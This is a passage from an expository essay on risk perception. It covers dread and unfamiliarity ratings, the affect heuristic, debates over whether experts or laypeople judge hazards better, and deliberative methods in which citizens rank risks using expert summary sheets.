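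This supports the wider-question view less than it seems to. Suppose an industry kills 20 people a year in 99 years out of 100, and 100,000 people in the other year. A typical year has 20 deaths, but the long-run average is about 1,020. Someone who believes this and calls the industry very risky may be judging expected deaths, and may disagree with the experts only about how often disasters happen and how bad they are. Those are factual questions, and laypeople can get them wrong. Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident so far, killed about 30 people within months. In 2005 a group of UN agencies estimated that its radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Estimates that include small doses across Europe run to tens of thousands of deaths, spread over decades.

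Disasters matter little for most of the 30 activities, so they can't be the whole explanation. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly by combining death estimates for normal and disastrous years with ratings of dread and lethality.

A big accident may also deserve more attention than its death toll alone would justify, because of what people learn from it. Some analysts have proposed counting an accident that kills N people as Nᵃ deaths, with a greater than 1. If a is 1.5, one accident that kills 100 people counts as 1,000 deaths, ten times as much as 100 accidents that kill one person each. Slovic and colleagues thought no formula based only on N would work, and asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. Ratings of grief and suffering followed the number of deaths, but ratings of how much effort should go into preventing a repeat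 were higher for accidents that suggested a wider fault, such as a steering failure in a new model of car (3 killed), than for accidents that revealed nothing new, such as a bus skidding on ice (27 killed).

In a second study, 78 students rated how much a fatal accident involving each of 30 hazards would serve as a warning of worse to come. These ratings correlated 0.71 with unfamiliarity and 0.58 with dread. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to affect how people react to an accident, even though it does not make them rate the hazard as riskier beforehand. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, but the stricter regulation and lost business that followed cost far more than the direct damage. That reaction was reasonable to the extent that the accident exposed real gaps in the operators' understanding of their reactor, but students' ratings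 can't show whether it did.

### Feeling, risk and benefit

Slovic later thought that feelings produce much of this pattern. In his account, the affect heuristic, people quickly feel that something is good or bad and infer both its risks and its benefits from that feeling.

The main clue is that people who think an activity highly beneficial often think it safe as well, even though dangerous activities that survive ought to be fairly useful, since people would otherwise have abandoned them. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic linked this inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit to how favourably the person felt about the activity overall. Fox-Glassman and Weber found almost no correlation between the two in averages across hazards, but they had different people make the two judgements. The relation also doesn't hold for everyone. Tiemann and Tiemann, whose 1983 analysis Slovic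 and colleagues describe, found one group of "polarized" people who paired high benefit with low risk, and another group who saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial.

Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson tested the idea in two experiments published in 2000. In one, they made people judge quickly, which left less time for analysis, and the inverse relation became stronger. In the other, they told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, for example that nuclear power has large benefits. Many participants then lowered their estimate of its risks, although they had learned nothing about its safety. Emir Efendić, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2022 with more than 1,500 people and found the same effect.

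These results are a problem for the defence of lay judgement. Someone weighing control, fairness and the chance of catastrophe has no reason to think a technology safer after learning that it is cheap. Slovic sees feeling as compatible with reason, because a feeling can sum up long experience faster than any calculation. But if an advertiser can lower people's estimates of a risk by praising the product, those estimates are a poor measure of the qualities on the nine scales.

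### Is dread a reason or a bias?

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who wanted cost-benefit analysis to correct public alarm, thinks dread is mostly a bias. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee had found that people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18. The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi criticized the same tendency in public policy in *Risk within Reason* (1990), where they argued that society gave too much weight to unlikely but vivid dangers, such as terrorist attacks or traces of carcinogens, and did too little to reduce voluntary risks such as driving and diet.

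Sunstein also doubts that there is a clear moral distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks. People in Los Angeles don't choose to breathe smog, for example, but many of them choose to live there. He thinks the underlying questions are how much people know about a danger and how difficult or expensive it would be to avoid, and analysts can take account of both.

In "Fear of Democracy", a 2006 review of Sunstein's book in the *Harvard Law Review*, Dan Kahan, Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil objected that he treats citizens as bad calculators. They argued that people tend to fear activities that offend their idea of a good society. Someone who values equality and distrusts big business readily believes that industrial pollution is dangerous, while someone who prizes self-reliance worries more that gun control will leave people defenceless. In a survey of about 1,800 Americans,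 such outlooks predicted beliefs about risk better than education or political party did. If disputes about risk are partly disputes about how to live, an expert agency that dismisses public fears as errors takes sides in those disputes without admitting it.

Sunstein replied in the same volume with "Misfearing". He accepted much of the evidence but thought it described one more source of error. People who know little about a subject rely on those they trust, and groups that talk mainly among themselves can become confident in false beliefs. If people dislike a company and therefore believe that its harmless pesticide kills thousands, he saw no democratic reason to write that belief into law.

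On questions of fact, Sunstein's argument is stronger than Kahan and colleagues'. Their own theory implies that people's outlooks distort their view of the evidence, and a false death toll is still false even if the outlook behind it deserves respect. Sunstein's reply is much weaker against people who accept the figures and still object, for instance because a danger falls on a few neighbours who never agreed to it. The nine scales mix factual beliefs with objections of this kind. Whether a hazard "kills many people at once" is largely a factual matter, but people may object to an "involuntary" risk even when everyone knows the odds.

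Fischhoff, Watson and Hope proposed a way of keeping the two apart, which Slovic and colleagues describe. They define the riskiness of a technology as

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x measures one consequence, such as deaths among the public, deaths among workers, illness or dread, and each w is the weight it deserves. Suppose technology A scores 60 for deaths and 20 for dread, and technology B scores 30 and 90. With weights of 0.8 on deaths and 0.2 on dread, A is the riskier by 52 to 42. With equal weights B is the riskier by 60 to 40. Someone who thinks dread is only a bias can give it a weight of zero, but then has to defend the zero in public. Slovic and colleagues say that scientists have no special insight into what the weights should be.

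### The averaging objection

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg criticised the statistics behind the map. Dread and unfamiliarity together account for much of the variation in group averages of perceived risk (60% in Fox-Glassman and Weber's data). But when Sjöberg analysed individuals' ratings, factors of this kind explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Averaging alone can produce such a difference. Suppose that 20% of the variation in individual ratings reflects differences between hazards that everyone perceives, and the other 80% is personal. If the personal part varies independently between people, averaging over 95 people shrinks it from 80% of the original variation to less than 1%, while the shared part stays at 20%. The shared part then makes up about 96% of the remaining variation.

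Slovic and colleagues had already looked for this problem in the answers of 95 laypeople. The table shows how strongly four qualities correlated with perceived risk, first across hazards and then across people judging the same hazard.

| Quality | Across 30 hazards, using group averages | Across people, mean of 30 hazards | Across people, nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal if something goes wrong | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
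| Dreaded | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Kills many people at once | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Voluntary | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.20 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in dread account for only about 6% of the variation in how risky people considered nuclear power. Voluntariness, Starr's starting point, was almost unrelated to perceived risk even in the averages, although it may still affect which risks people accept.

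Slovic and colleagues had expected the individual correlations to be low. One person's ratings contain slips and habits, such as avoiding the ends of a scale, and averaging removes these. A correlation across people also requires them to disagree. If everybody dreads nuclear power, dread can't explain why some think it riskier than others do, but it may still be why they all think it risky. Gardner and colleagues sought out people who disagreed, questioning 367 people ranging from members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, to nuclear engineers. They found many of the same relationships across individuals that earlier studies had found across hazards.

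Given this reply, the map still holds as a description of hazards, and it can help an agency predict that people will worry more about a reactor than about lawnmowers. But the claim that laypeople have a richer concept of risk also requires that individual citizens take these qualities into account when they judge a danger, and the evidence that they do is modest. Sjöberg also suspected that dread is a consequence of perceived risk, not a cause. A person who has already decided that something is very dangerous will naturally say that they dread it.

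### Repeating the 1978 study

Researchers have used the ideas of dread and unfamiliarity in hundreds of studies, on subjects from avian flu to genetically modified food and, lately, artificial intelligence, but few have returned to the original list of hazards. Fox-Glassman and Weber did so 35 years later, with a more varied group of participants. Their participants' ranking of the risks had a correlation of 0.83 with the 1978 ranking, and the ratings again reduced to two factors, similar to the original ones.

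Some hazards had changed position by 2013. Nuclear power was still highly dreaded, but it had dropped from the extreme end of the unfamiliarity factor to tenth of the 30 hazards. Vaccinations had risen on both dread and unfamiliarity. The factors had also changed a little. Involuntary and uncontrollable hazards scored high mainly on unfamiliarity in 1978, but on dread in 2013. The dread factor accounted for 37% of the variation among hazards, up from 21%. Both samples were too small for a formal comparison of the two maps.

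One result from 1978 was not replicated in 2013. In 1978, the activities with the highest risk scores were usually the ones people most wanted to make safer (correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups). In 2013, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant. Handguns had the highest risk score, yet participants on average found their present level of risk about acceptable. Participants apparently also wanted skiing to become at least seven times safer and police work more than 12 times safer. These answers are strange enough to suggest that some figures in the published table are beside the wrong activities. If so, we can infer little from the low correlations about whether people still want the government to act on the risks they rate highest.

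## The case that the gap is overstated

In a 2001 review of nine comparisons of expert and lay risk judgements, Gene Rowe and George Wright, who research judgement and forecasting, found little evidence that the two groups differed or that the experts were more accurate. They doubted that experts and laypeople really see risks differently, though both people who think the public misjudges risks and people who think the public is judging something wider assume that they do.

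Seven of the nine studies reported substantial differences between experts and lay people, but Rowe and Wright argue that the researchers could not tell whether expertise had caused them. One of the two exceptions is a 1987 study in which Jeryl Mumpower and colleagues found that undergraduates rated the political riskiness of countries much as professional analysts did. The other is a study of the North Sea oil industry that Wright himself had led.

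### Fifteen experts and some notorious hazards

The belief that experts are more accurate rested almost entirely on the study with 15 experts. In their 2009 chapter, Wright and colleagues add that the study's researchers asked participants to judge "risk" and then compared the answers with death rates, without making this standard clear to the lay participants. A student who gave nuclear power a high score because of what a meltdown could do was therefore counted as less accurate, even though she had answered the question as she understood it.

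The 15 experts in that study also gave 26 of the 30 hazards higher risk scores than any lay group did, whereas specialists in later studies mostly gave lower ratings than the public. Wright and colleagues suspect that the panel's lack of specialist knowledge is part of the reason. The scoring rule may be a simpler explanation. Scores started at 10 and had no upper limit, and the experts used a much wider range of numbers, which would raise nearly all their scores however worried they were.

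Later researchers did recruit specialists, but mostly to judge hazards that already worried the public, such as chemicals, radioactive waste and the millennium bug (the feared failure of computers at the start of 2000). If experts and laypeople agreed about 90 hazards out of 100, but researchers studied only the ten that people were arguing about, every study would find a gap and readers would think such gaps were normal.

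Wright, Pearman and Yardley (2000), in *Risk Perception in the U.K. Oil and Gas Production Industry*, studied less notorious hazards. Their experts were loss-prevention managers, whose job is to stop accidents in the industry, and their non-experts were students and managers without that expertise. Everyone read seven short descriptions of hazardous events in the North Sea. The experts rated the events no less risky overall than the non-experts did, and the non-experts disagreed among themselves hardly more than the experts did.

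The two groups did differ about the qualities of the hazards. The loss-prevention managers believed more strongly that the risks were controllable and precisely known, and that they posed little threat to future generations. This is the reverse of the 15-expert study, where the groups agreed about the hazards' qualities but disagreed about the overall risk. Wright, Pearman and Yardley used regression to try to identify which qualities explained each group's overall ratings, but the results were inconclusive.

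They inferred that studies of extreme hazards had probably exaggerated the difference between experts and the public. That is reasonable as a claim about the average hazard, though seven scenarios from one industry are weak evidence for it. It is less reassuring for a government, because even if the gap is wide only for nuclear waste, pesticides and a few other hazards, those are the contested ones that ministers have to make decisions about.

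### Sex, education and income

Experts in technical fields are mostly well-educated, well-paid men. Women worry more than men about most risks, and people with lower incomes or less education tend to rate most risks higher, as Sjöberg reported in *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* (1996). These demographic differences alone would make a panel of engineers appear less worried than a national sample.

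None of the nine studies matched the two groups on such characteristics, and several gave few details about the participants. Thomson and colleagues quote figures from a later Dutch study of the millennium bug, in which 93% of the experts were men and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of the laypeople. The experts were also ten years younger on average.

The table combines those shares of men and women with invented ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Men give an average rating of 40 and women 60, whether or not they are experts.

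| Group | Men's average rating | Women's average rating | Share of men | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40 | 60 | 93% | 41.4 |
| Laypeople | 40 | 60 | 63% | 47.4 |

If expertise has no effect on how people rate a risk, experts and lay people can still differ on average because more of the experts are men. For example, if men rate the risk 20 points lower than women do, and the share of men is 30 percentage points higher among experts, the experts' average will be six points lower (0.30 × 20 = 6). A researcher who looked only at the averages would report that experts see less risk. Comparing men with men and women with women removes the gap.

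The same arithmetic limits how much this objection can explain. With these shares, only three-tenths of the difference between the sexes enters the comparison, so if the researcher had found a 30-point gap, sex would account for six points of it. In the Pew Research Center's 2015 comparison of American scientists with the American public, 88% of the scientists thought genetically modified food safe to eat, against 37% of the public and 47% of the men in the public. Replacing the whole lay sample with men would have cut the gap from 51 points to 41. Education and income might explain some of the remaining gap, but their effects would have to be very large to explain all of it.

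Some evidence also counts directly against a demographic explanation. If experts gave low ratings because they were comfortable, educated men, they should give low ratings to nearly everything. In Sweden, Sjöberg found that specialists in nuclear waste saw much less risk in it than the public did, but rated non-nuclear risks about the same as the public. They even agreed with the public about radon in houses, which is also a source of radiation, so the reason for their low ratings of nuclear waste was specific to nuclear waste.

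Matching also has drawbacks. Thomson and colleagues point out that computer experts are typically young, highly educated men, so a panel chosen to mirror the population would no longer represent the profession. Education is also partly what makes someone an expert. A researcher who compares toxicologists only with people with doctorates in other sciences will learn what toxicology adds to scientific training, which is a narrower question than whether toxicologists and citizens see chemicals differently.

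### Underwriters and students

After the 1978 study of lethal events, the psychologist James Shanteau suggested repeating it with people whose work involves causes of death, such as life-insurance analysts. Wright and colleagues took up the idea in 2002, comparing university students with life underwriters, who decide whether to insure an applicant and on what terms. They also asked for frequencies instead of "risk", which made the answers less likely to reflect dread or concerns about fairness.

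Participants judged the likelihood of dying from a condition and its lethality, meaning the chance that a person who has the condition will die of it. The two can differ greatly. For example, rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms, but hardly anyone in Britain dies of it. Participants estimated both quantities directly and also compared the conditions in pairs, choosing the deadlier one and estimating how many times deadlier it was.

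| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Putting the conditions in order | Both groups did fairly well |
| Estimating likelihood and lethality directly | Both groups' estimates were too high; the students did no worse than the underwriters |
| Choosing the deadlier of two conditions | The underwriters did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant |
| Estimating how many times deadlier | The underwriters did significantly better, but both groups' ratios were too small |

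The last error is understating how much risks differ. If one condition kills 100 times as many people as another, somebody who answers "20 times" has the order right but the ratio too low. Both groups consistently made this error. The underwriters understated the differences less, perhaps because their work trains them to judge such ratios. Insurers commonly price an unhealthy applicant as a multiple of a standard one.

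The students' direct estimates of lethality were as good as the underwriters', even though the firm's chief underwriter said that this question captured the essence of his daily work. An artificial task is therefore a weaker explanation for the experts' poor showing on lethality than on likelihood, which underwriters seldom estimate. Wright and colleagues concluded that the experts had a small advantage on several measures.

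The experiment tested what underwriters know from memory. At work an underwriter can look up a mortality table, and a student given the same table might not know which row to use. So the finding is a reason to distrust numbers that experts offer off the cuff, in an interview or at a public hearing. It does not show that students would set insurance premiums as well as underwriters do. Most disputes between agencies and citizens involve written assessments based on data, and no one in this experiment was allowed to consult data.

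### Do experts think about risk more simply?

A second part of the received view is that dread and control affect only laypeople's ratings. Lennart Sjöberg, who had criticised the statistics behind the map of dread and unfamiliarity, calls this an urban legend. In *Risk communication between experts and the public*, he argues that the claim came from the same small panel and that few people checked its basis.

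His argument turns on the difference between the structure of a set of ratings and their level. Structure means which qualities of a hazard go with a higher rating, and level means how high the ratings are. As an invented example, suppose that laypeople's ratings follow the formula

risk = 20 + 8 × dread

where dread runs from 1 to 7. If experts think only about deaths, their ratings should not rise with dread at all once the number of deaths is held constant. But if their ratings follow

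risk = 5 + 8 × dread

they respond to dread exactly as laypeople do and simply see 15 points less risk throughout.

Sjöberg says that later research on real specialists fits the second pattern. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg (2006) goes further and says that experts' risk ratings match the public's in level as well as structure, except that experts give drastically lower ratings to risks they are responsible for managing. On this account, a nuclear engineer would rate the risks of pesticides much as the public does.

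If he is right, both older views are weaker. Supporters of expert ranking can no longer assume that specialists rate risk only by the number of deaths, and defenders of the public can no longer say that only laypeople consider a hazard's other qualities. But the similarity he describes is loose, because the usual qualities explain so little of the variation in individual ratings that experts and laypeople could respond to them alike and still differ in most of what determines their ratings.

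Thomson and colleagues found that experienced helicopter pilots' ratings of riskiness were associated with features of the flying, such as altitude and darkness, while trainees' ratings were associated with human factors, such as stress and crew coordination. This is weak evidence of a difference between the groups, because the researchers had a computer pick the best predictors from 15 candidates, separately for each incident and in two small groups. That method easily picks up chance patterns in the sample.

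Sjöberg also describes a study in which experts and the public judged the risk of nuclear waste and then guessed how the other group saw it. The public thought the experts saw a little more risk than they actually did. The experts thought the public saw more risk than it actually did, so they overestimated the gap between the two groups, though a real gap remained. Sjöberg suggests that the experts hear mostly from especially concerned citizens, whose views are more extreme than average.

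### When experience improves judgement

People in some professions make excellent judgements. When American weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days, and for certain kinds of weather their forecasts have beaten the available statistical methods. In a 1994 review that tried to explain why some experts are this good and others are not, Fergus Bolger and Wright counted six studies in which the experts had performed well and nine in which they had performed badly.

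They proposed two conditions for good performance. The task has to resemble the expert's real work, including the units in which the expert gives the answer. It also has to be learnable, meaning that experts have relevant data to reason from and get prompt, clear feedback on whether they were right. They expect experts to do poorly if either condition is missing, and if both are, there is no reason to expect a professional to beat a beginner.

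A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. An underwriter who wrongly accepts an applicant may find out 20 years into a 25-year policy, when someone else probably has the job. Underwriters may never learn that they wrongly rejected someone, because the company doesn't track the people it turns away. Acting on a judgement can also distort the feedback on it. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn gave the example of a busy waiter who decides which customers look stingy, serves them badly and takes their small tips as proof that he was right.

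Repetition doesn't improve people's judgement unless they have a reason to pay attention. Willem Wagenaar and Gideon Keren found that blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week, were no better than laypeople at judging how often certain hands come up. Weather forecasters have a reason to pay attention because users complain when forecasts are wrong.

Many of the hazards that experts and the public argue about are hard to learn in this way, because the harm is rare, delayed or new. Wright and colleagues give the example of BSE, or "mad cow disease". In 1989 a British government working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood thought it very unlikely that the disease would affect human health, and politicians drew selectively on such advice to reassure the public. In 1996 the government announced that a new and fatal brain disease in people was probably linked to BSE. Four years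 later, epidemiologists calculated that the human disease might eventually kill between 63 and 136,000 people in Great Britain. The toll so far is under 200. The working party was wrong, and the epidemiologists' estimate was right but so wide that it was of limited use. Neither group had a series of similar epidemics to learn from.

Thomson and colleagues think that Bolger and Wright's account is too pessimistic about rare events. Unlike the chance of rain, which changes daily, the chance that a helicopter's hydraulic system will fail stays much the same for years, so people can learn a lot from a few well-studied failures. After each accident in the Turkish army's helicopters, a committee of officers, test pilots and technicians visits the site and sends every unit a report that divides the blame in percentages, such as 70% equipment, 15% maintenance and 15% pilot error. Pilots discuss the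 report among themselves, but trainees hear about accidents only in class, where instructors probably give rare and common ones similar time. This may be why the trainees overrated the rare ones.

If that is right, it makes sense to ask what happens after a panel of experts is wrong. An industry that investigates and publishes its near misses can give its specialists real knowledge of very rare events. Specialists in a field that has not yet had a disaster to investigate lack that knowledge, and depend on models whose errors they have had little chance to discover.

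### Later studies

The comparison of pilots and trainees meets several of Rowe and Wright's objections. All the participants were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy, they judged incidents from their own work, and the researchers checked the ratings against an accident record. The pilots rated five of the 13 incidents significantly less risky than the trainees did, and none significantly more. Some of those five differences may be due to chance, since only the one for electrical failures is large enough to remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The pilots' ratings also matched the accident record more closely, which is firmer evidence of a difference between the groups. But the pilots were about 11 years older than the trainees, which could explain some of the difference, and results for trainee pilots may not apply to the public.

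*Radiation risk perception* (2014) covers the notorious hazards again, with experts who know the subject. They saw less risk than the general population in nuclear waste and in an accident at a nuclear installation, but more in medical X-rays and natural radiation. A difference in sex or income would tend to push all four ratings the same way, so it cannot easily explain why the experts' ratings were lower for two hazards and higher for the other two. The small early panel of 15 experts had also rated X-rays higher and nuclear power lower than the lay groups did, so its results do not seem misleading on this point, at least.

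The largest of these studies, *Expert and lay judgements of danger and recklessness in adventure sports* (Ebert and Durbach, 2022), compared 362 experienced skiers with 2,080 laypeople. Participants read about an invented person, such as a practised ski tourer who plans to ski down a famous mountain, and rated how dangerous and how reckless this was on nine-point scales. This way, everyone judged the same event. If the researchers had asked people how dangerous the descent would be for themselves, beginners and experts would have been rating different risks.

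Ebert and Durbach changed one detail at a time in a scenario about a skier named Steve. In one version the descent had killed about 1 skier in 160,000, and in another 1 in 1,600. In others Steve was a novice, or was skiing to raise money for the charity that cared for his mother. The experienced skiers gave lower ratings of danger and recklessness overall than the laypeople did. Their ratings also depended more on the death rate and Steve's competence, and less on whether he was skiing for charity.

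The complaints about tiny panels, experts outside their field and hazards chosen because they were already controversial don't apply to this comparison, but the complaint about demographics partly does. About 70% of the laypeople in the main online survey were women, while backcountry skiers are mostly men, and that could account for some of the difference in overall ratings. Self-selection could also contribute, since people who think skiing is safe are more likely to take it up. Gender is a less likely reason for the skiers' stronger response to the death rate, though education might contribute to that. The skiers made more use of a correct death rate, but the researchers supplied it, so this doesn't show that the skiers would have known it.

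## The case for dividing the work: experts describe, laypeople rank

A fourth view of expert and lay judgement is that specialists should describe each hazard as accurately as they can, and ordinary citizens who have studied the descriptions should decide which hazards are worst. This procedure relies on researchers being able to give a death rate to a layperson as easily as to an experienced skier.

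The reason to divide the work is that a ranking needs both facts and values, as the EPA's experts found when they could not work out from their data how to weigh cancers against damaged wetlands. Experts who produce the ranking alone put their own values into it, often without anyone noticing. A ranking taken from an opinion poll reflects people's mistakes about death rates as well as their values.

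Some official American bodies accepted this reasoning in the 1990s. Resources' *Comparative Risk and the States* reports that the EPA's Science Advisory Board, when it reviewed the agency's ranking of environmental problems, stressed that no amount of science could replace subjective judgement and recommended involving laypeople. The US National Academies, in *Understanding Risk* (1996), described analysis and deliberation as complementary ways of learning about a risk and reaching agreement on it. *Citizens' Jury on Comparing Environmental Risks* (Gakhal and Chen, 2020) describes a jury that the EPA funded in Minnesota in 1996. Its 20 members heard about 12 environmental issues and ranked them by how seriously they threatened human health, ecosystems and quality of life.

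Vermont's experience suggests that study can make a large difference to how laypeople rank risks. In an informal survey, Vermonters feared contaminated drinking water most, and indoor air pollution and radon least. A committee of citizens then spent a year learning about environmental problems in the state. It ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the largest risks, as the EPA's experts had, and put drinking water in the middle. The committee members were not the people who had answered the survey, so the comparison doesn't measure how much anyone changed their mind. The state's budget continued to match the survey more closely than the committee's ranking.

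Ortwin Renn and his colleagues, who studied citizen panels on hazards, thought that people are more likely to accept a decision if officials involve them from the start. They also saw that officials might resist because citizens who are worried about their health may recommend expensive programmes that reduce a risk only slightly, and because "the public" consists of many groups that want different things.

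### How the Carnegie Mellon method works

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the most thoroughly tested version of this division of labour. They included the engineer Granger Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists who had first mapped dread and unfamiliarity. The EPA's 1987 ranking had led to about 50 state, regional and national exercises, according to Fischhoff's *Setting Priorities among Risks* (2013). In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) objected that most such rankings described risks inconsistently, and that nobody had assessed whether the results were valid or reproducible.

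In *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, Morgan, DeKay and Fischbeck compare the lay participants to a jury. Before the participants meet, the organisers have to decide what counts as one risk. This choice can change the order of the ranking, as it could in the EPA's. The Carnegie Mellon team recommends categories that match the way an agency divides its responsibilities, so that some office can act on the result. Most exercises have used between 6 and 14 hazards, because participants find longer lists confusing.

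The organisers then choose the attributes they will use to describe every hazard. Some are consequences, such as average deaths a year, serious injuries and the most deaths in a single event. The psychometric studies supply others, such as whether people can control their own exposure and how well scientists understand the danger. Participants can therefore consider or ignore these attributes, depending on what they care about.

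Experts then write a summary sheet for each hazard, usually four pages long and always in the same layout. A table on the first page covers all the attributes. The other pages explain how the hazard causes harm, who is exposed to it and what is already being done about it. Where the evidence allows, the experts give low and high estimates alongside their best one.

Participants read the sheets and rank the hazards by overall judgement, which the researchers call holistic ranking. They then say how important each attribute is to them, and the organisers work out the ranking those answers imply. In the simplest version, each hazard's score is a weighted sum of its attributes, as in Fischhoff, Watson and Hope's riskiness formula, but with the participant's own weights. The table shows an invented example for a participant who gives a weight of 0.5 to deaths, 0.2 to the worst single event and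 0.3 to illness and injury.

| Hazard | Deaths | Worst single event | Illness and injury | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 60 | 10 | 100 | 62 |
| Airplane crash | 20 | 100 | 5 | 31.5 |
| Bites and stings | 10 | 0 | 60 | 23 |

Suppose this participant had put airplane crashes first in her holistic ranking, while her own weights put infectious disease first by a wide margin. She may realise that she was picturing a crash and had forgotten about the illness. Or she may decide that one terrible event matters more to her than she had said, though to justify her original order she would have to give the worst event just over 40% of the total weight. The method doesn't determine which ranking is right, but it makes her choose between them knowing that they conflict.

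After revising their rankings, participants discuss the hazards in a small group and try to agree on a group ranking. Each person then privately writes a final ranking, which can differ from the group's by any amount.

### The fictitious middle school

The team tested the method on 22 health and safety risks to pupils at the fictional Centerville Middle School. The risks ranged from common infectious diseases and accidental injuries to lightning and airplane crashes. Using an invented school let the researchers give every group identical facts and meant that no participant had a child there.

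*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports a test of the method on 218 risk managers. Participants' holistic rankings were reasonably consistent with the rankings computed from their weights, both for individuals and for groups. This is some evidence that participants had a stable view of which risks were worse, since random rankings would have no reason to match the computed ones. Both this consistency and the agreement between participants were lower for one set of risks that the researchers labelled "high-variance".

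Two later studies used laypeople. In *Ecological Risk Ranking* (2004), Willis, DeKay and colleagues had 23 Americans rank ten hazards in a fictional Midwestern county, with harm to wildlife and ecosystems among the attributes. In *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks*, a 2010 discussion paper, five groups of eight or nine people in China ranked ten environmental hazards based on a Chinese city's regulatory programmes. The two kinds of ranking were again consistent in both studies.

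Agreement among participants also rose during the sessions. Researchers measure it by calculating the correlations between the rankings of every pair of participants and averaging them.

| Participants | Average agreement at the start | Average agreement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| US risk managers (middle school) | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| US laypeople (fictional county) | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Chinese laypeople (city hazards) | 0.29 | 0.70 |

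The American laypeople agreed with one another much less than the risk managers did at the start, but about as much by the end. The figures can't show whether the laypeople agreed with the managers, because the two studies used different lists of hazards.

The risk managers often produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about how important the attributes were. When one hazard is worse than another on nearly every attribute, people with very different values will rank the two alike. In the invented table, for example, infectious disease scores higher than bites and stings on every attribute, so any set of weights will put it higher. Value disagreements may therefore matter less than politicians assume, at least for such hazards, and much of the final order can depend on what the experts wrote on the sheets.

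### Terrorist attacks and natural disasters

In a harder test in 2012, 26 members of the public ranked ten threats to the United States in three workshops, one in Pittsburgh and two in Santa Monica, California. Most had answered online advertisements, and each received $100 for five or six hours' work. Their sheets described the threats using 17 attributes, including damage to the economy, psychological harm and disruption of government.

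| Hazard | Order by expected deaths | Final order, all participants | Range of the three group rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Hurricanes | 4.5 (tied) | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Tornadoes | 4.5 (tied) | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 2 | 5 | 1 to 6 |
| Terrorist bombing | 7 | 6 | 5 to 7 |
| Toxic chemical accident | 8 | 7 | 5 to 8 |
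| Oil spill | 9 | 8 | 7 to 8 |
| Anthrax attack | 6 | 9 | 9 to 10 |
| Cyber-attack | 10 | 10 | 9 to 10 |

The rank correlation between any two of the three groups' rankings is between about 0.78 and 0.88. The overall ranking has a correlation of 0.83 with a ranking by the analysts' estimates of expected deaths. Participants ranked a nuclear detonation and an anthrax attack each three places lower than their expected deaths would put them, so they were not simply moving the most frightening hazards up.

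Participants typically said they had considered 15 of the 17 attributes. For each kind of harm, 85% to 100% of them said it had mattered to their ranking, compared with 39% to 69% for the qualities from the psychometric studies, such as control and scientific understanding. These laypeople considered more than deaths, but most of what they added was other kinds of harm. This only partly supports the idea that dread and lack of control are central to the public's considered view of risk.

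The informed laypeople's ranking also differed from official policy. The Department of Homeland Security's strategic review listed six main drivers of risk, of which four concerned terrorism and only one concerned natural disasters. In this case, the laypeople's ranking was closer to the analysts' estimates than the department's priorities were.

*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) tested whether deliberation had made the difference by comparing rankings from the method's workshops with those from a nationally representative survey of RAND's American Life Panel. The survey drew on people's quick, intuitive reactions, while the workshops encouraged slower analysis. The workshop rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias. However, different people took part in the two exercises, so some of the difference may come from who they were. The workshop participants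 were willing to spend most of a day discussing oil spills for $100, and may have been unusual to begin with.

Participants still disagreed about nuclear terrorism after deliberating. One group ranked it first and another sixth, and individuals' final ranks were spread across the list with no clear peak. Some participants thought an attack unlikely because no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon. Others argued that weapons always advance and spread, so somebody eventually would. The sheets could not help much because this hazard had the widest range of estimates of the ten. When experts don't know how likely something is, giving their figures to citizens doesn't remove the uncertainty.

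Average agreement rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in one group and from 0.15 to 0.54 in another. In the third group it rose from 0.44 to 0.54, which could easily be chance. The researchers also checked whether recent news had swayed participants. Hurricane Sandy struck the east coast between the first and second workshops, but they found no significant effect on how participants ranked hurricanes. Successive groups ranked hurricanes fourth, third and second, but three small groups are too few to distinguish a trend from chance.

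### From ranking risks to choosing options

Researchers have also used similar methods to ask citizens about policy options, especially low-carbon ways of generating electricity, because a ranking of hazards does not show which remedies people prefer.

In 2010, Lauren Fleishman, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and Granger Morgan published a study of 60 people from community groups in Pittsburgh. Participants imagined that Congress had ordered a cut in carbon dioxide from future power plants. They read about the costs and benefits of ten technologies, then ranked the technologies and seven realistic combinations of them, alone and in groups. They liked energy efficiency best, followed by nuclear power, coal plants that capture and bury their carbon dioxide, and wind. Their favourite combination included all four.

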